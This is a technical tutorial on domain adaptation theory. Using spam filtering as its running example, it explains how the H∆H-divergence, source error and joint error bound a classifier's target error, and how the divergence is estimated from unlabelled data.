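# Domain adaptation bounds: what the distance between training data and new data says about error

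## Source domain, target domain and the error on each

Domain adaptation is the part of machine learning that deals with models trained on data from one population and used on data from another. A domain adaptation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how often a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, will be wrong on the second population. In the usual example, a company trains a spam filter on mail that people have marked as spam or legitimate, then installs it for a new user whose mail looks different.

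The loss of accuracy can be severe. In *A semi-supervised Spam mail detector*, Pfahringer tried two standard learning methods on data from a 2006 spam-filtering contest, which supplied one mailbox of 4,000 labelled messages and another of 2,500. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two categories, misclassified 0.95% of messages when trained on part of the first mailbox and tested on the rest. When trained on the first mailbox and tested on the second, it misclassified 20.56%. The error rate of naive Bayes, a simpler method that weighs each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, rose from 3.075% to 51.20%, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Pfahringer tentatively suggested that the messages had over a hundred thousand attributes and the two mailboxes used them differently, so a learner could rely on a subset that worked in only one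 mailbox.

Pfahringer could measure the error on the second mailbox because its messages were labelled. A mail provider usually has no labels for its users' mail. Bickel and Scheffer's *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples* describes a provider with several million accounts. Labelled mail is plentiful in public collections, including messages caught by "spam traps" (addresses posted on the web in an invisible font for spammers to harvest), but none of these collections resembles what a particular user receives. Users will not tag their own messages, and privacy and legal constraints forbid the provider's staff to read them, although a program may process the unlabelled inbox. The practical question is how much the provider can say about a filter's error on users' mail, given labelled messages from the public collections and only unlabelled ones from the inboxes.

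### Domains, classifiers and disagreement

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard definitions for the case of two labels, 0 and 1 (legitimate and spam, say). A **domain** consists of a probability distribution over inputs, which determines what kinds of message turn up and how often, and a labelling rule f, which gives the correct label for each input. The rule can return a fraction when the label is partly a matter of chance. For example, f(x) = 0.9 means that a message like x is spam nine times in ten. The labelled training data came from the **source** domain S, and people will use the model in the **target** domain T.

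A classifier h assigns 0 or 1 to every input. The learner picks h from a **hypothesis class** H, the set of classifiers it can choose from. One example is the set of all classifiers that add up a weight for each word in a message and compare the total with a cut-off. The **source error** ε_S(h) is the probability that h is wrong on an input drawn from the source domain, and the **target error** ε_T(h) is the same probability for the target domain. Developers can't observe either error directly, so they estimate it with the **empirical error**, the share of mistakes h makes on a finite labelled sample.

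The theory also relies heavily on the **disagreement** between two classifiers, which is the probability, under a given distribution, that they give different answers. Measuring it requires no labels. Suppose two filters run on the same unlabelled inbox of 2,500 messages and differ on 400 of them. Their disagreement there is 16%, and since exactly one of the two must be wrong on each of those 400 messages, their error rates on that inbox add up to at least 16%. The disagreement doesn't show how the errors divide between the two filters or how many messages both get wrong.

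Thresholds on a line form a hypothesis class simple enough to work through by hand. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, such as the share of a message's words that also occur in the user's earlier mail. The classifier h_t returns 1 for inputs below t and 0 for the rest. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) builds all its examples from this class. Two thresholds, h_0.45 and h_0.5, differ only on inputs from 0.45 up to but not including 0.5, so their disagreement is the share of inputs in that interval. That share is 5% if the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 25% if the target inputs are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6.

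### What can change between source and target

The inputs, the labelling rule or both can change. A change in only the distribution of the inputs is called **covariate shift**, "covariate" being a statistician's word for an input variable. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) credit the term to Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Shimodaira had in mind sample surveys whose respondents are not distributed like the whole population. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives such an example. A researcher who stands in a city's main square and asks whether the city is overpopulated will mostly meet people who live in the crowded centre, and will hear "yes" more often than a door-to-door survey would. Residents of any given district answer as they would have at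 home, but the mix of districts in the sample differs from that of the city.

A classifier's error can change between domains even when the correct rule stays the same. Take the two thresholds again, and suppose that h_0.5 is the correct rule in both domains while the learner has chosen h_0.45. The classifier is wrong only on inputs between 0.45 and 0.5. That interval contains 5% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs, so the source error is 5% and the target error is 25%. If all the target inputs were above 0.6, the target error would be zero.

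For spam, Bickel and Scheffer assume covariate shift, meaning that users receive different mail but agree about what counts as spam. This is only roughly true, because the labelling rule differs between users for gray mail, which is mail that one user could reasonably call spam and another could reasonably want. Chang, Yih and McCann studied these messages in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* and concluded that even an optimal filter will do poorly on them unless it takes each user's preferences into account. In *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, Yih, McCann and Kolcz note that these disagreements cause trouble for both training and evaluating filters.

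Kouw and Loog use "concept shift" for cases where only the rule changes and the inputs do not. Their example is a medical study that predicts remission or complications, where doctors later widen the definition of a complication. The study still covers the same sort of patients, but some of the correct answers have changed. A textbook chapter, *Environment and Distribution Shift*, gives an extreme example. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped overnight, the pictures would look the same, so nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone.

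### Why the ordinary theory is not enough

Generalization theory is a large body of theorems about how well a classifier's error on a sample predicts its error on fresh data. These theorems assume that the sample and the fresh data come from the same distribution. Kouw and Loog trace this limitation to Hoeffding's inequality, which underlies the simplest of the theorems. The inequality limits how far a sample average strays from its own expected value, but not from the expected value under another distribution. A provider that collected ten times as much source mail could therefore estimate ε_S more precisely, but would learn nothing more about ε_T.

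Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, point out a second difference. Within one domain, a learner can check whether its hypothesis class H suits the task, because if no classifier in H is good, all of them will do badly on a large training sample. This check fails across two domains, because a labelling rule can match some classifier in H on source inputs but differ from every classifier in H on target inputs. Ben-David and colleagues thought such cases unlikely in realistic problems when H is rich enough, but no theorem proves this.

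The ordinary theory is still needed, since the source error and the disagreements must also be estimated from finite samples. These samples must be larger when the hypothesis class is richer, because a learner with enough classifiers to choose from will find one that fits its sample by luck.

The usual measure of richness is the **VC dimension**, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a set of points if every possible assignment of 0s and 1s to those points is produced by some classifier in the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point, since t can be on either side of it. They cannot shatter two points a < b, because labelling a with 0 and b with 1 would require a threshold at or below a but above b. Their VC dimension is therefore 1. Vaughan (2011), in *Infinite Function Classes and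 VC Dimension*, counts the labellings and finds that thresholds produce m + 1 of the 2^m possible ones on m points. For ten points, that is 11 out of 1,024.

Classifiers that label points inside an interval 1 and points outside it 0 have VC dimension 2. They matter here because the region where two thresholds disagree is always an interval. Linear classifiers on n features have VC dimension n + 1. The dimension often grows with the number of adjustable parameters, but some classes with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension.

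What makes the number useful is a theorem that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1971. As Ben-David (2015), in *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1*, states it, a class has finite VC dimension if and only if it has uniform convergence, meaning that a large enough sample brings the empirical error of every classifier in the class close to its true error at once, whatever the distribution. (The note also shows that the theorem needs a technical condition which textbooks tend to leave out.)

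### Upper bounds, and when they are vacuous

An upper bound is a guarantee that some quantity is no larger than a stated number. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give the ordinary one for a single domain. Draw m labelled examples at random. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in a class of VC dimension V has a true error no greater than its empirical error plus

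√( (4/m) · ( V ln(2em/V) + ln(4/δ) ) ).

With δ = 0.05, for 95% confidence, and 4,000 messages, as in the first mailbox of the spam contest, the added term for thresholds (V = 1) is about 0.12. A threshold that makes no mistakes on the sample then has a true error of at most about 12%, a guarantee that is loose but still informative. For linear classifiers on 200 features (V = 201), the added term is 0.97, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. With only 2,500 messages, that term rises to 1.17.

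An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a ceiling of 1.17 would hold for any classifier, including one that is always wrong. A bound of 1 or more is **vacuous**, meaning it is correct but gives no information about how well the classifier will do. A linear filter on 200 features might be excellent on fresh mail from the same mailbox, and the formula would still give 1.17, because it has to cover the least favorable distribution and the least favorable choice of classifier from the class. Vaughan calls a bound of this type "meaningless" for a class of infinite VC dimension, since the added term never shrinks as more data arrives.

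### The bound in words

The domain adaptation bound caps the target error at the sum of three terms. The first is the source error, which requires only labelled source data to estimate.

A divergence measures how much the input distributions of the two domains differ, counting only differences that change how often two classifiers in the hypothesis class H disagree. In the threshold example, h_0.45 and h_0.5 disagree on 5% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs. The divergence depends on the pair of classifiers in H with the largest change in disagreement between domains. Estimating it requires only unlabelled inputs from both domains. It compares two whole distributions, unlike a novelty score, which measures how much a single input differs from the training inputs.

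The last term is the **joint error** λ, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. It is small when one filter would work well for both populations, whether or not the learner has found that filter. Gray mail raises λ because no single filter can satisfy two users who want opposite things done with the same message. Estimating λ requires target labels, which the provider lacks.

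The 2006 paper contains the first version of this result. It defined a domain only as a distribution over inputs and assumed that both domains shared one labelling rule. It focused mainly on representations, the features a model computes from an input before classifying it, and tried out the theory on a part-of-speech tagger moved from financial news to biomedical abstracts. A second conference paper followed in 2007. The 2010 journal article by Ben-David and colleagues extends both papers by giving each domain its own labelling rule and by covering the case where the learner has a few target labels as well as many source labels. Redko and colleagues, who cite the first paper under 2007, regard the 2006 and 2010 papers as the first rigorous study of the problem.

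The 2010 article assumes no particular relationship between source and target, so its guarantee is relative to λ and sets no absolute limit on the error unless λ is known. The article focuses mainly on the divergence because the two labelling rules were expected to differ little in practice.

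## The bound and its proof

Ben-David and colleagues (2010) prove the three-term bound in two stages. They first prove a cruder result, Theorem 1, which does not involve the hypothesis class H. They then replace two of its terms with ones that depend on H.

### A first bound from the L1 distance

Theorem 1 measures the change in inputs with the **L1 distance**:

d₁ = 2 · sup |Pr_S[B] − Pr_T[B]|

Here B ranges over all sets of inputs that have a probability under both distributions, and "sup" (supremum) means the largest value the expression takes or approaches. If messages of some kind make up 10% of source mail and 35% of target mail, d₁ is at least 2 × (0.35 − 0.10) = 0.5. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no inputs in common. The total variation distance is half of d₁.

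For any classifier h, the theorem gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁ + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }

where E_S and E_T are averages over source and target inputs. When both labelling rules return only 0 or 1, the last term is the share of inputs on which they differ, taken in whichever domain has the smaller share.

The proof changes the labelling rule first and the inputs second. Switching from the source's labelling rule to the target's, while keeping the source inputs, raises the error of h by at most E_S|f_S − f_T|. Switching to the target inputs then leaves the set of inputs on which h is wrong unchanged, so the probability of that set can rise by at most ½d₁. Changing the inputs first gives the same result with E_T in place of E_S, so the theorem can use the smaller of the two. The published proof has the full d₁ because it adds up both the increases and the decreases in probability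 between the two distributions. *Lecture 2* (Feng and Tian, 2024), a set of course slides, uses the tighter argument to show that half of d₁ is enough.

The bound can use the smaller average because the distance term covers any gap between the two averages. Suppose the two rules differ only on gray mail, which makes up 2% of source messages and 10% of target messages. The last term is then 0.02, although the change of rule could cause the filter to misclassify 10% of target messages. But the share of gray mail has risen by 8 percentage points, so ½d₁ is at least 0.08, and the two terms add up to at least 0.10.

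Ben-David and colleagues objected to the L1 distance because nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it counts differences between the domains that cannot affect the error of any classifier in H.

An artificial example has both problems. Suppose source inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a range divided into a billion equal cells. The cells are grouped into neighbouring pairs, and a coin toss chooses one cell from each pair. Target inputs are uniformly distributed over the chosen cells. The other cells contain half of the source inputs and none of the target inputs, so d₁ = 1 and Theorem 1 is vacuous.

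Samples of ordinary size would not reveal the difference. Among 2,500 target inputs, the chance that no two come from the same pair of cells is over 99%, and a sample with no such repeat looks just like one from the source. The difference also barely affects threshold classifiers. Two of them disagree on the interval between their thresholds, which consists of whole pairs of cells except perhaps at its ends. Each whole pair is equally probable in both domains, so the probability that the two classifiers disagree differs between the domains by at most two billionths.

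### Counting only disagreements

The remedy is to compare the two distributions only on sets where two classifiers in H disagree. Each pair h and h′ in H gives a new classifier, h(x) ⊕ h′(x), which returns 1 where they disagree and 0 where they agree (⊕ is "exclusive or"). These classifiers make up the **symmetric-difference class** H∆H (read "H delta H"). If H is the class of thresholds, the members of H∆H are interval classifiers. If H is the class of linear classifiers on two features, the members of H∆H typically return 1 on two opposite wedges formed by two crossing boundary lines.

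The **H∆H-divergence** is

d = 2 · sup |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|

where the supremum is over all pairs h, h′ in H, and ε_S(h, h′) is the disagreement between h and h′ under the source distribution. It can never exceed d₁, because it takes the supremum over fewer sets. If H contained every possible classifier, every set would be a disagreement region and d would equal d₁. If H contained only one classifier, d would be 0. For thresholds in the billion-cell example, d is at most four billionths, while d₁ is 1.

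Unlike the L1 distance, d can also be estimated from unlabelled samples when H has finite VC dimension. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) still lists this among d's main advantages over total variation.

The factor of 2 is a convention carried over from the L1 distance. Feng and Tian drop it, so their divergence is half of d. If errors count as 1 and correct answers as 0, ½d is also the "discrepancy distance" that Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh introduced in 2009, as Redko and colleagues point out. Anyone comparing published values has to check which definition each source uses.

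The definition uses pairs of classifiers because the proof relies on the region where two classifiers disagree. In their 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues used this region in the proof but stated the bound with a simpler quantity, the H-divergence, which is twice the largest change in how often a single classifier returns 1. The following year, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues introduced H∆H in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* and presented their theorem as essentially the 2006 result "with a small correction".

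An example with two mail filters shows why the bound needs the H∆H-divergence instead of the H-divergence. Filter A flags messages that contain the word "prize", and filter B flags messages that contain a link. Half of the source messages contain both, and the rest contain neither. Half of the target messages contain only the word, and the other half contain only a link. Each filter flags half of the mail in both domains, so if A and B are the only classifiers in H, the H-divergence is 0. Yet A and B agree on all source mail and disagree on all target mail. If A is right about every message in both domains, B has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. The 2006 inequality would wrongly guarantee that B's target error is 0. The H∆H-divergence is 2, its maximum, so the corrected bound allows a target error of 1.

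### The theorem and its three steps

The **ideal joint classifier** h* is the member of H that achieves the joint error λ:

λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*)

Theorem 2 of the 2010 article then holds for every classifier h in H:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

This is the population form of the bound, which uses the true divergence d. The published statement uses an estimate of d and adds a term for sampling error.

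Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the proof as a triangle inequality around the best joint classifier. For any three classifiers or labelling rules, the disagreement between two of them under a given distribution is at most the sum of their disagreements with the third. This is easy to see when all three return only 0 or 1, because if two of them give different answers for an input, the third must differ from one of them.

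**Step 1.** Apply the triangle inequality on the target to h, h* and the target's labelling rule:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*)

In words, wherever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or h and h* disagree.

**Step 2.** Replace the target disagreement with the source disagreement. Both h and h* belong to H, so they are one of the pairs in the definition of d, and their disagreement changes by at most ½d between the domains:

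ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½d

**Step 3.** Apply the triangle inequality on the source to h, h* and the source's labelling rule:

ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*)

Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Substituting steps 2 and 3 into step 1 gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*)

and the last two terms add up to λ. ∎

Only step 2 moves from one domain to the other, and it uses no labels. The proof goes through h* because the target's labelling rule may lie outside H. If it does, the region where h differs from that rule might not be a disagreement region of any pair in H, and d would then not limit how much the region's probability changes between domains. The proof compares each domain's labelling rule only with h*, whereas Theorem 1 compares the two rules with each other.

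The argument is still used with little change. *Euclid's Gift* (2025), which uses geometry tasks to improve spatial reasoning in models that handle images and text, reproduces it in an appendix as the "standard domain-adaptation bound".

The proof also makes no assumption about how the target arose, so the target may depend on the classifier. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) applies the same inequality to people who change their behaviour in response to a deployed model. There, T is the population that results from deploying h, and both d and λ depend on the deployed h.

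Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh extended the approach beyond right-or-wrong errors. Their version, as Redko and colleagues present it, covers any bounded measure of error that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, such as the absolute difference between two numbers. The squared difference is excluded because it violates the triangle inequality. The squared difference between 0 and 2 is 4, but those from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

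### A different reference classifier, and a comparison with Theorem 1

Any member of H could take the place of h* in the three steps, and h* is simply the choice that gives the smallest total. Feng and Tian also try h_T, the classifier in H with the lowest target error. If the learner has found the classifier h with the lowest source error in H, then ε_S(h) is at most ε_S(h_T), and the bound becomes

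ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h_T) + 2ε_S(h_T) + ½d

This version compares the learned classifier with h_T, the classifier in H with the lowest error on the target. The learned classifier does nearly as well as h_T on the target if h_T also makes few mistakes on the source and the divergence is small.

Theorem 2 isn't always tighter than Theorem 1. Feng and Tian point to the case where source and target are identical. Suppose the best classifier in H is wrong on 10% of inputs, and the learner has found it. Both the L1 distance and the difference between the labelling rules are 0, so Theorem 1 gives the exact error, 10%. In Theorem 2 the divergence is also 0, but λ includes the same 10% twice, once for each domain, so the bound is 30%. Passing through h* therefore loosens the bound when no classifier in H is accurate, even if nothing has changed between the domains.

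### The same limit in the other direction

Exchanging S and T leaves both d and λ unchanged, since d depends on the size of a difference and λ is a sum. The same three steps therefore prove that

ε_S(h) ≤ ε_T(h) + ½d + λ

and the two inequalities together give

|ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)| ≤ ½d + λ

This result is a special case of the 2010 article's Lemma 4, which deals with a weighted average of source and target error. Setting the target weight to zero gives the inequality above.

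The two-sided form limits how far the target error can fall below the source error, as well as how far it can rise above it. If a filter is wrong on 40% of source messages and ½d + λ is 0.1, its target error must lie between 30% and 50%. A small divergence and a small λ therefore guarantee that the two errors are similar, but they guarantee a low target error only if the source error is also low.

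*Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* gives a lower bound on error that involves neither d nor λ. Suppose the share of spam rises from 30% of source mail to 60% of target mail, while the share that a filter flags rises only from 30% to 40%. The true share has risen by 30 percentage points and the flagged share by 10, so the filter's error rates in the two domains must add up to at least 20%. Its error is therefore at least 10% in one of them. Using this bound requires knowing the share of spam in the target, but not the label of each message.

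### A worked example

In the threshold example, source inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and target inputs between 0.2 and 1.2. The correct rule in both domains is h_0.5, and the learner has chosen h_0.55.

The learned classifier is wrong only on inputs from 0.5 up to 0.55. That interval contains 5% of source inputs, so ε_S = 0.05. The correct rule belongs to H and makes no mistakes in either domain, so h* = h_0.5 and λ = 0.

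The divergence is determined by the interval whose probability changes most between source and target. The two distributions are identical between 0.2 and 1, where any interval of width w has probability w under both. The stretch from 0 to 0.2 contains 20% of source inputs and no target inputs, and the reverse is true from 1 to 1.2. In an interval that covers both stretches, these differences cancel, so no interval's probability changes by more than 0.2. Therefore ½d = 0.2 and d = 0.4.

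The bound is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.25. The true target error is 0.05, because the interval from 0.5 to 0.55 also contains 5% of target inputs. Putting the numbers into the proof locates the excess:

| Step | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*) | 0.05 | 0 + 0.05 |
| 2. ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½d | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.20 |
| 3. ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0 |

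All of the slack comes from step 2, because the divergence depends on the pair of classifiers whose disagreement changes most between the two domains. One such pair is h_1 and h_1.2, which never disagree on source inputs but disagree on 20% of target inputs. The pair that matters here, h_0.5 and h_0.55, disagrees equally often in both domains. A fifth of the target inputs lie outside the range of the source inputs, but the learned classifier labels all of them correctly.

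The L1 distance gives the same bound here. The distributions differ on two stretches that are themselves intervals, so d₁ is also 0.4, and Theorem 1 with Feng and Tian's factor of one half gives 0.25. (As published, with the full d₁, it gives 0.45.) Restricting the distance to disagreement regions removes differences that no pair of classifiers in H could detect, as in the billion-cell example, but the bound must still allow for the worst pair in H. The theorem can't use the actual pair because identifying h* requires target labels. It also has to hold for every classifier the learner might have chosen, including h_1.2, for which the extra 0.2 would be actual error.

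## Estimating the divergence from unlabelled data

In the worked example, both input distributions were known, but a mail provider has only samples from them. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence from these samples by training a **domain classifier** to predict which of the two domains an input came from. The more accurate the classifier is, the larger the estimate.

### The procedure

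1. Label every source input 0 and every target input 1. The original labels, spam or legitimate, play no part.
2. Train a classifier from H to predict the new labels, using only part of the data.
3. Run the trained classifier on the rest and compute its balanced error e, the average of its error rate on source inputs and its error rate on target inputs.
4. Report 2(1 − 2e).

| Balanced error e | Estimate 2(1 − 2e) | Half the estimate, as the bound uses it |
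|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The error has to be balanced because the samples may differ in size. With 9,000 source messages and 1,000 target messages, a classifier that always predicts "source" is wrong 10% of the time. Putting that 0.1 into the formula would give a divergence of 1.6. The balanced error averages the error rates on the two samples, which are 0 and 1, so it is 0.5 and the correct estimate is 0.

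Researchers usually call the result the proxy A-distance, after the "A-distance" that Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke introduced in *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (2004). Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, define it as 1 − 2e, so their values must be doubled to match those here. They drew equal numbers of source and target texts and trained a domain classifier based on DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. They recommend the measure when there are enough examples to train the classifier properly.

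### Why the formula works

Lemma 2 of the 2010 article links the domain classifier's error to the H-divergence, which is twice the largest change in how often a single classifier returns 1. Suppose h returns 1 on a share p_S of the source sample and a share p_T of the target sample. As a domain classifier, h is wrong on p_S of the source inputs and on 1 − p_T of the target inputs. Its balanced error is therefore

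e = ½(p_S + 1 − p_T), which rearranges to 1 − 2e = p_T − p_S

The classifier with the lowest balanced error is thus the one with the largest rise from p_S to p_T, and the H-divergence between the two samples is

d̂_H = 2(1 − 2 · min e)

where the minimum is over all classifiers in H. The lemma assumes that H also contains the opposite of each of its classifiers. A classifier that gets the domains backwards, with e = 0.8, then has an opposite with e = 0.2, so falls in frequency count as much as rises.

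Lemma 2 uses errors on the samples, whereas step 3 uses errors on held-out data. The difference is large when H is rich. A linear classifier on 1,600 features can typically separate any 800 messages from any other 800, even if both groups are random halves of one mailbox. Its error on those messages is then 0, so d̂_H is 2 even though both halves come from the same distribution. Liu and He (2024) demonstrated this effect in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*. They randomly split images from one collection into three groups and trained a neural network to predict each image's group. With 1,000 images per group, the network memorised the training images and reached 100% accuracy on them, but its accuracy on new images was about 33%, the same as guessing.

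### Why the estimate is too low for a guarantee

Held-out data removes this inflation, but apart from sampling error, the estimate is still a lower bound on the divergence in the theorem. Training may miss the best domain classifier in H, which makes e too high and the estimate too low. The procedure also uses single classifiers, while the bound uses the disagreement between pairs. If H includes a classifier that always returns 0, the region that any h in H marks is also the region where h disagrees with that classifier. The H∆H-divergence therefore covers every region that the H-divergence does, and usually more.

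Threshold classifiers show how much this can matter. Suppose source inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and target inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. The best threshold for telling the domains apart labels everything below 0.6 "target". It gets all target inputs right and 60% of source inputs wrong, so e = 0.3 and the estimate is 0.8. Thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6 disagree only on the interval between them, which contains 20% of source inputs and all target inputs. Labelling that interval "target" and everything else "source" gives e = 0.1, and the H∆H-divergence is 1.6.

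Suppose that h_0.4 is the correct rule in both domains and the learner has chosen h_0.6. The source error is 0.2, λ is 0, and the target error is 1, because the two thresholds disagree on every target input. The true divergence gives a bound of 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, which equals the target error. Using the estimate instead would give 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, which is below the target error and therefore not a valid bound.

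For thresholds the remedy is simple, since searching over intervals finds the true divergence. For linear classifiers, the domain classifier would need to be a small network that combines two linear boundaries. Ben-David and colleagues used a single linear classifier because it required no new methods. They acknowledged that a valid bound requires an upper bound on the divergence, which is computationally intractable to find.

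Ben-David and colleagues noted in 2006 that even approximating the lowest error a single linear classifier can achieve is NP-hard for arbitrary distributions, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They trained their domain classifier by minimising a smooth penalty that is never smaller than the error. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023) reports that even weak learning, which means doing slightly better than guessing, is computationally hard when nothing is assumed about the data. Training could therefore produce a domain classifier with e close to 0.5 when another linear classifier would separate the domains well. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends hardness results to inputs with a bell-shaped distribution, assuming that a standard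 cryptographic problem is hard.

These theorems concern the hardest cases, and ordinary training may come close to the optimum on real mail. However, a provider who measures e = 0.45 has no general way to confirm that it did. The search is easy when some linear classifier separates the domains perfectly, but then ½d = 1 and the bound is vacuous.

### How many unlabelled inputs a guarantee takes

Suppose a provider could find the best domain classifier for its samples. The samples might still differ less than the two populations do. Lemma 1, which Ben-David and colleagues adapted from the 2004 paper on data streams, limits this gap. For a class of VC dimension V and m inputs from each domain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

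d_H ≤ d̂_H + 4√( (V·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

Theorem 2 applies the lemma to H∆H. Because each member of H∆H combines two classifiers from H, the theorem replaces V with 2V, and the amount it adds to the bound is

4√( (2V·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

The 2010 article tested its ideas on Amazon product reviews, with 1,600 word and word-pair features and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per type of product. For linear classifiers V is then 1,601. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the calculation is:

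- 2V·ln(2m) = 3,202 × 9.21 ≈ 29,492
- ln(2/δ) = ln 40 ≈ 3.7
- (29,492 + 3.7) / 5,000 ≈ 5.90
- 4 × √5.90 ≈ 9.7

The correction is almost ten times the largest possible value of ½d, which is 1. It falls below 1 only at about 727,000 reviews from each domain. Smaller classes require far less data:

| Class H | VC dimension | Correction at m = 5,000 | Inputs per domain for a correction of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
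| Thresholds | 1 | 0.27 | 42,000 |
| Linear, 200 features | 201 | 3.4 | 10.9 million |
| Linear, 1,600 features | 1,601 | 9.7 | 98 million |

The published constant of 4 is larger than necessary. Lemma 1 gives a correction for d, but the bound contains only ½d, so a factor of 2 is enough. With that factor, the correction for the product reviews falls to 4.9, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 23 million examples per domain, still thousands of times more than the article used.

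Ben-David and colleagues left the correction out of their own calculations because, they said, their unlabelled samples were large. Their formula requires far larger samples for a guarantee, but they didn't claim one. They wanted to see whether the approximate bound rose and fell with the measured error, and stated that they had too little data for meaningful numerical values.

### Showing a difference takes far less data than ruling one out

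A provider who only wants to show that two domains differ needs just one domain classifier that can tell them apart. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the calculation in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, which examines whether two versions of a self-driving system met comparable traffic on their road tests. If the classifier is fixed before anyone looks at a held-out sample of N inputs, half from each domain, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true accuracy is no lower than its measured accuracy on that sample minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

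With N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.027. A measured error of 0.3 then means a true error of at most 0.327, and a divergence of at least 0.69 for any class that contains the domain classifier. The VC dimension doesn't enter this calculation, because the calculation concerns only one classifier, chosen in advance. An upper limit on the divergence has to hold for every other classifier in the class too, so it can take millions of inputs.

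Statisticians call this use of a domain classifier a classifier two-sample test. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes it as widely used for high-dimensional data. Other tests use a neural network's features without training a domain classifier. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) describes a version in which a network turns each image into a list of features, and the test compares the average features of the two samples. The analyst then shuffles the images between the samples many times, recomputing the gap each time, to see whether the original gap is larger than chance would produce.

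A test of this kind can give overwhelming evidence of a small difference between domains. The bound depends on the size of that difference, which a tiny p-value doesn't measure. When Lu and colleagues tried several versions of their network's features, the test rejected the hypothesis of identical distributions every time, even though the domain classifier's accuracy was only about 0.54 to 0.56. Those accuracies correspond to a divergence estimate between 0.16 and 0.24.

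### How the richness of H sets the reading

The same two samples can have almost any divergence, depending on H. If H contains only the two constant classifiers (always 0 and always 1), the divergence is 0 for every pair of domains, as Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). If H contains every possible classifier, ½d is the total variation distance (TV), and Lu and colleagues prove that the best domain classifier has an accuracy of ½(1 + TV).

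The estimate depends on the features as much as on the type of classifier. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues trained linear domain classifiers to separate financial news from biomedical abstracts, using 500,000 words from each. With all 3 million original features, the estimate was 1.796, which corresponds to a balanced error of about 5%. After they compressed the features to 200 random combinations, the estimate on the same text fell to 0.223, a balanced error of about 44%.

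Modern networks are at the rich end of this range. Liu and He took three large image collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, all gathered from the internet and meant to be varied. A network trained on a million images from each identified the source of new images correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. If the larger network had to choose between only two collections at a time, its balanced error would average at most 0.153 across the pairs, so the divergence estimate would average at least 1.39. That alone would add about 0.7 to the bound.

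Much of what the networks detected may be unrelated to what the pictures show. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) noticed that the three collections contain images of different original sizes, and that resizing them to a common size leaves faint traces. They gave three of the trained networks 1,000 computer-generated textures with no objects or scenes, each 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. Each network assigned between 746 and 831 of the textures to DataComp. When they resized all images in two steps to blur the traces, accuracy on real images fell from about 85% to about 70%.

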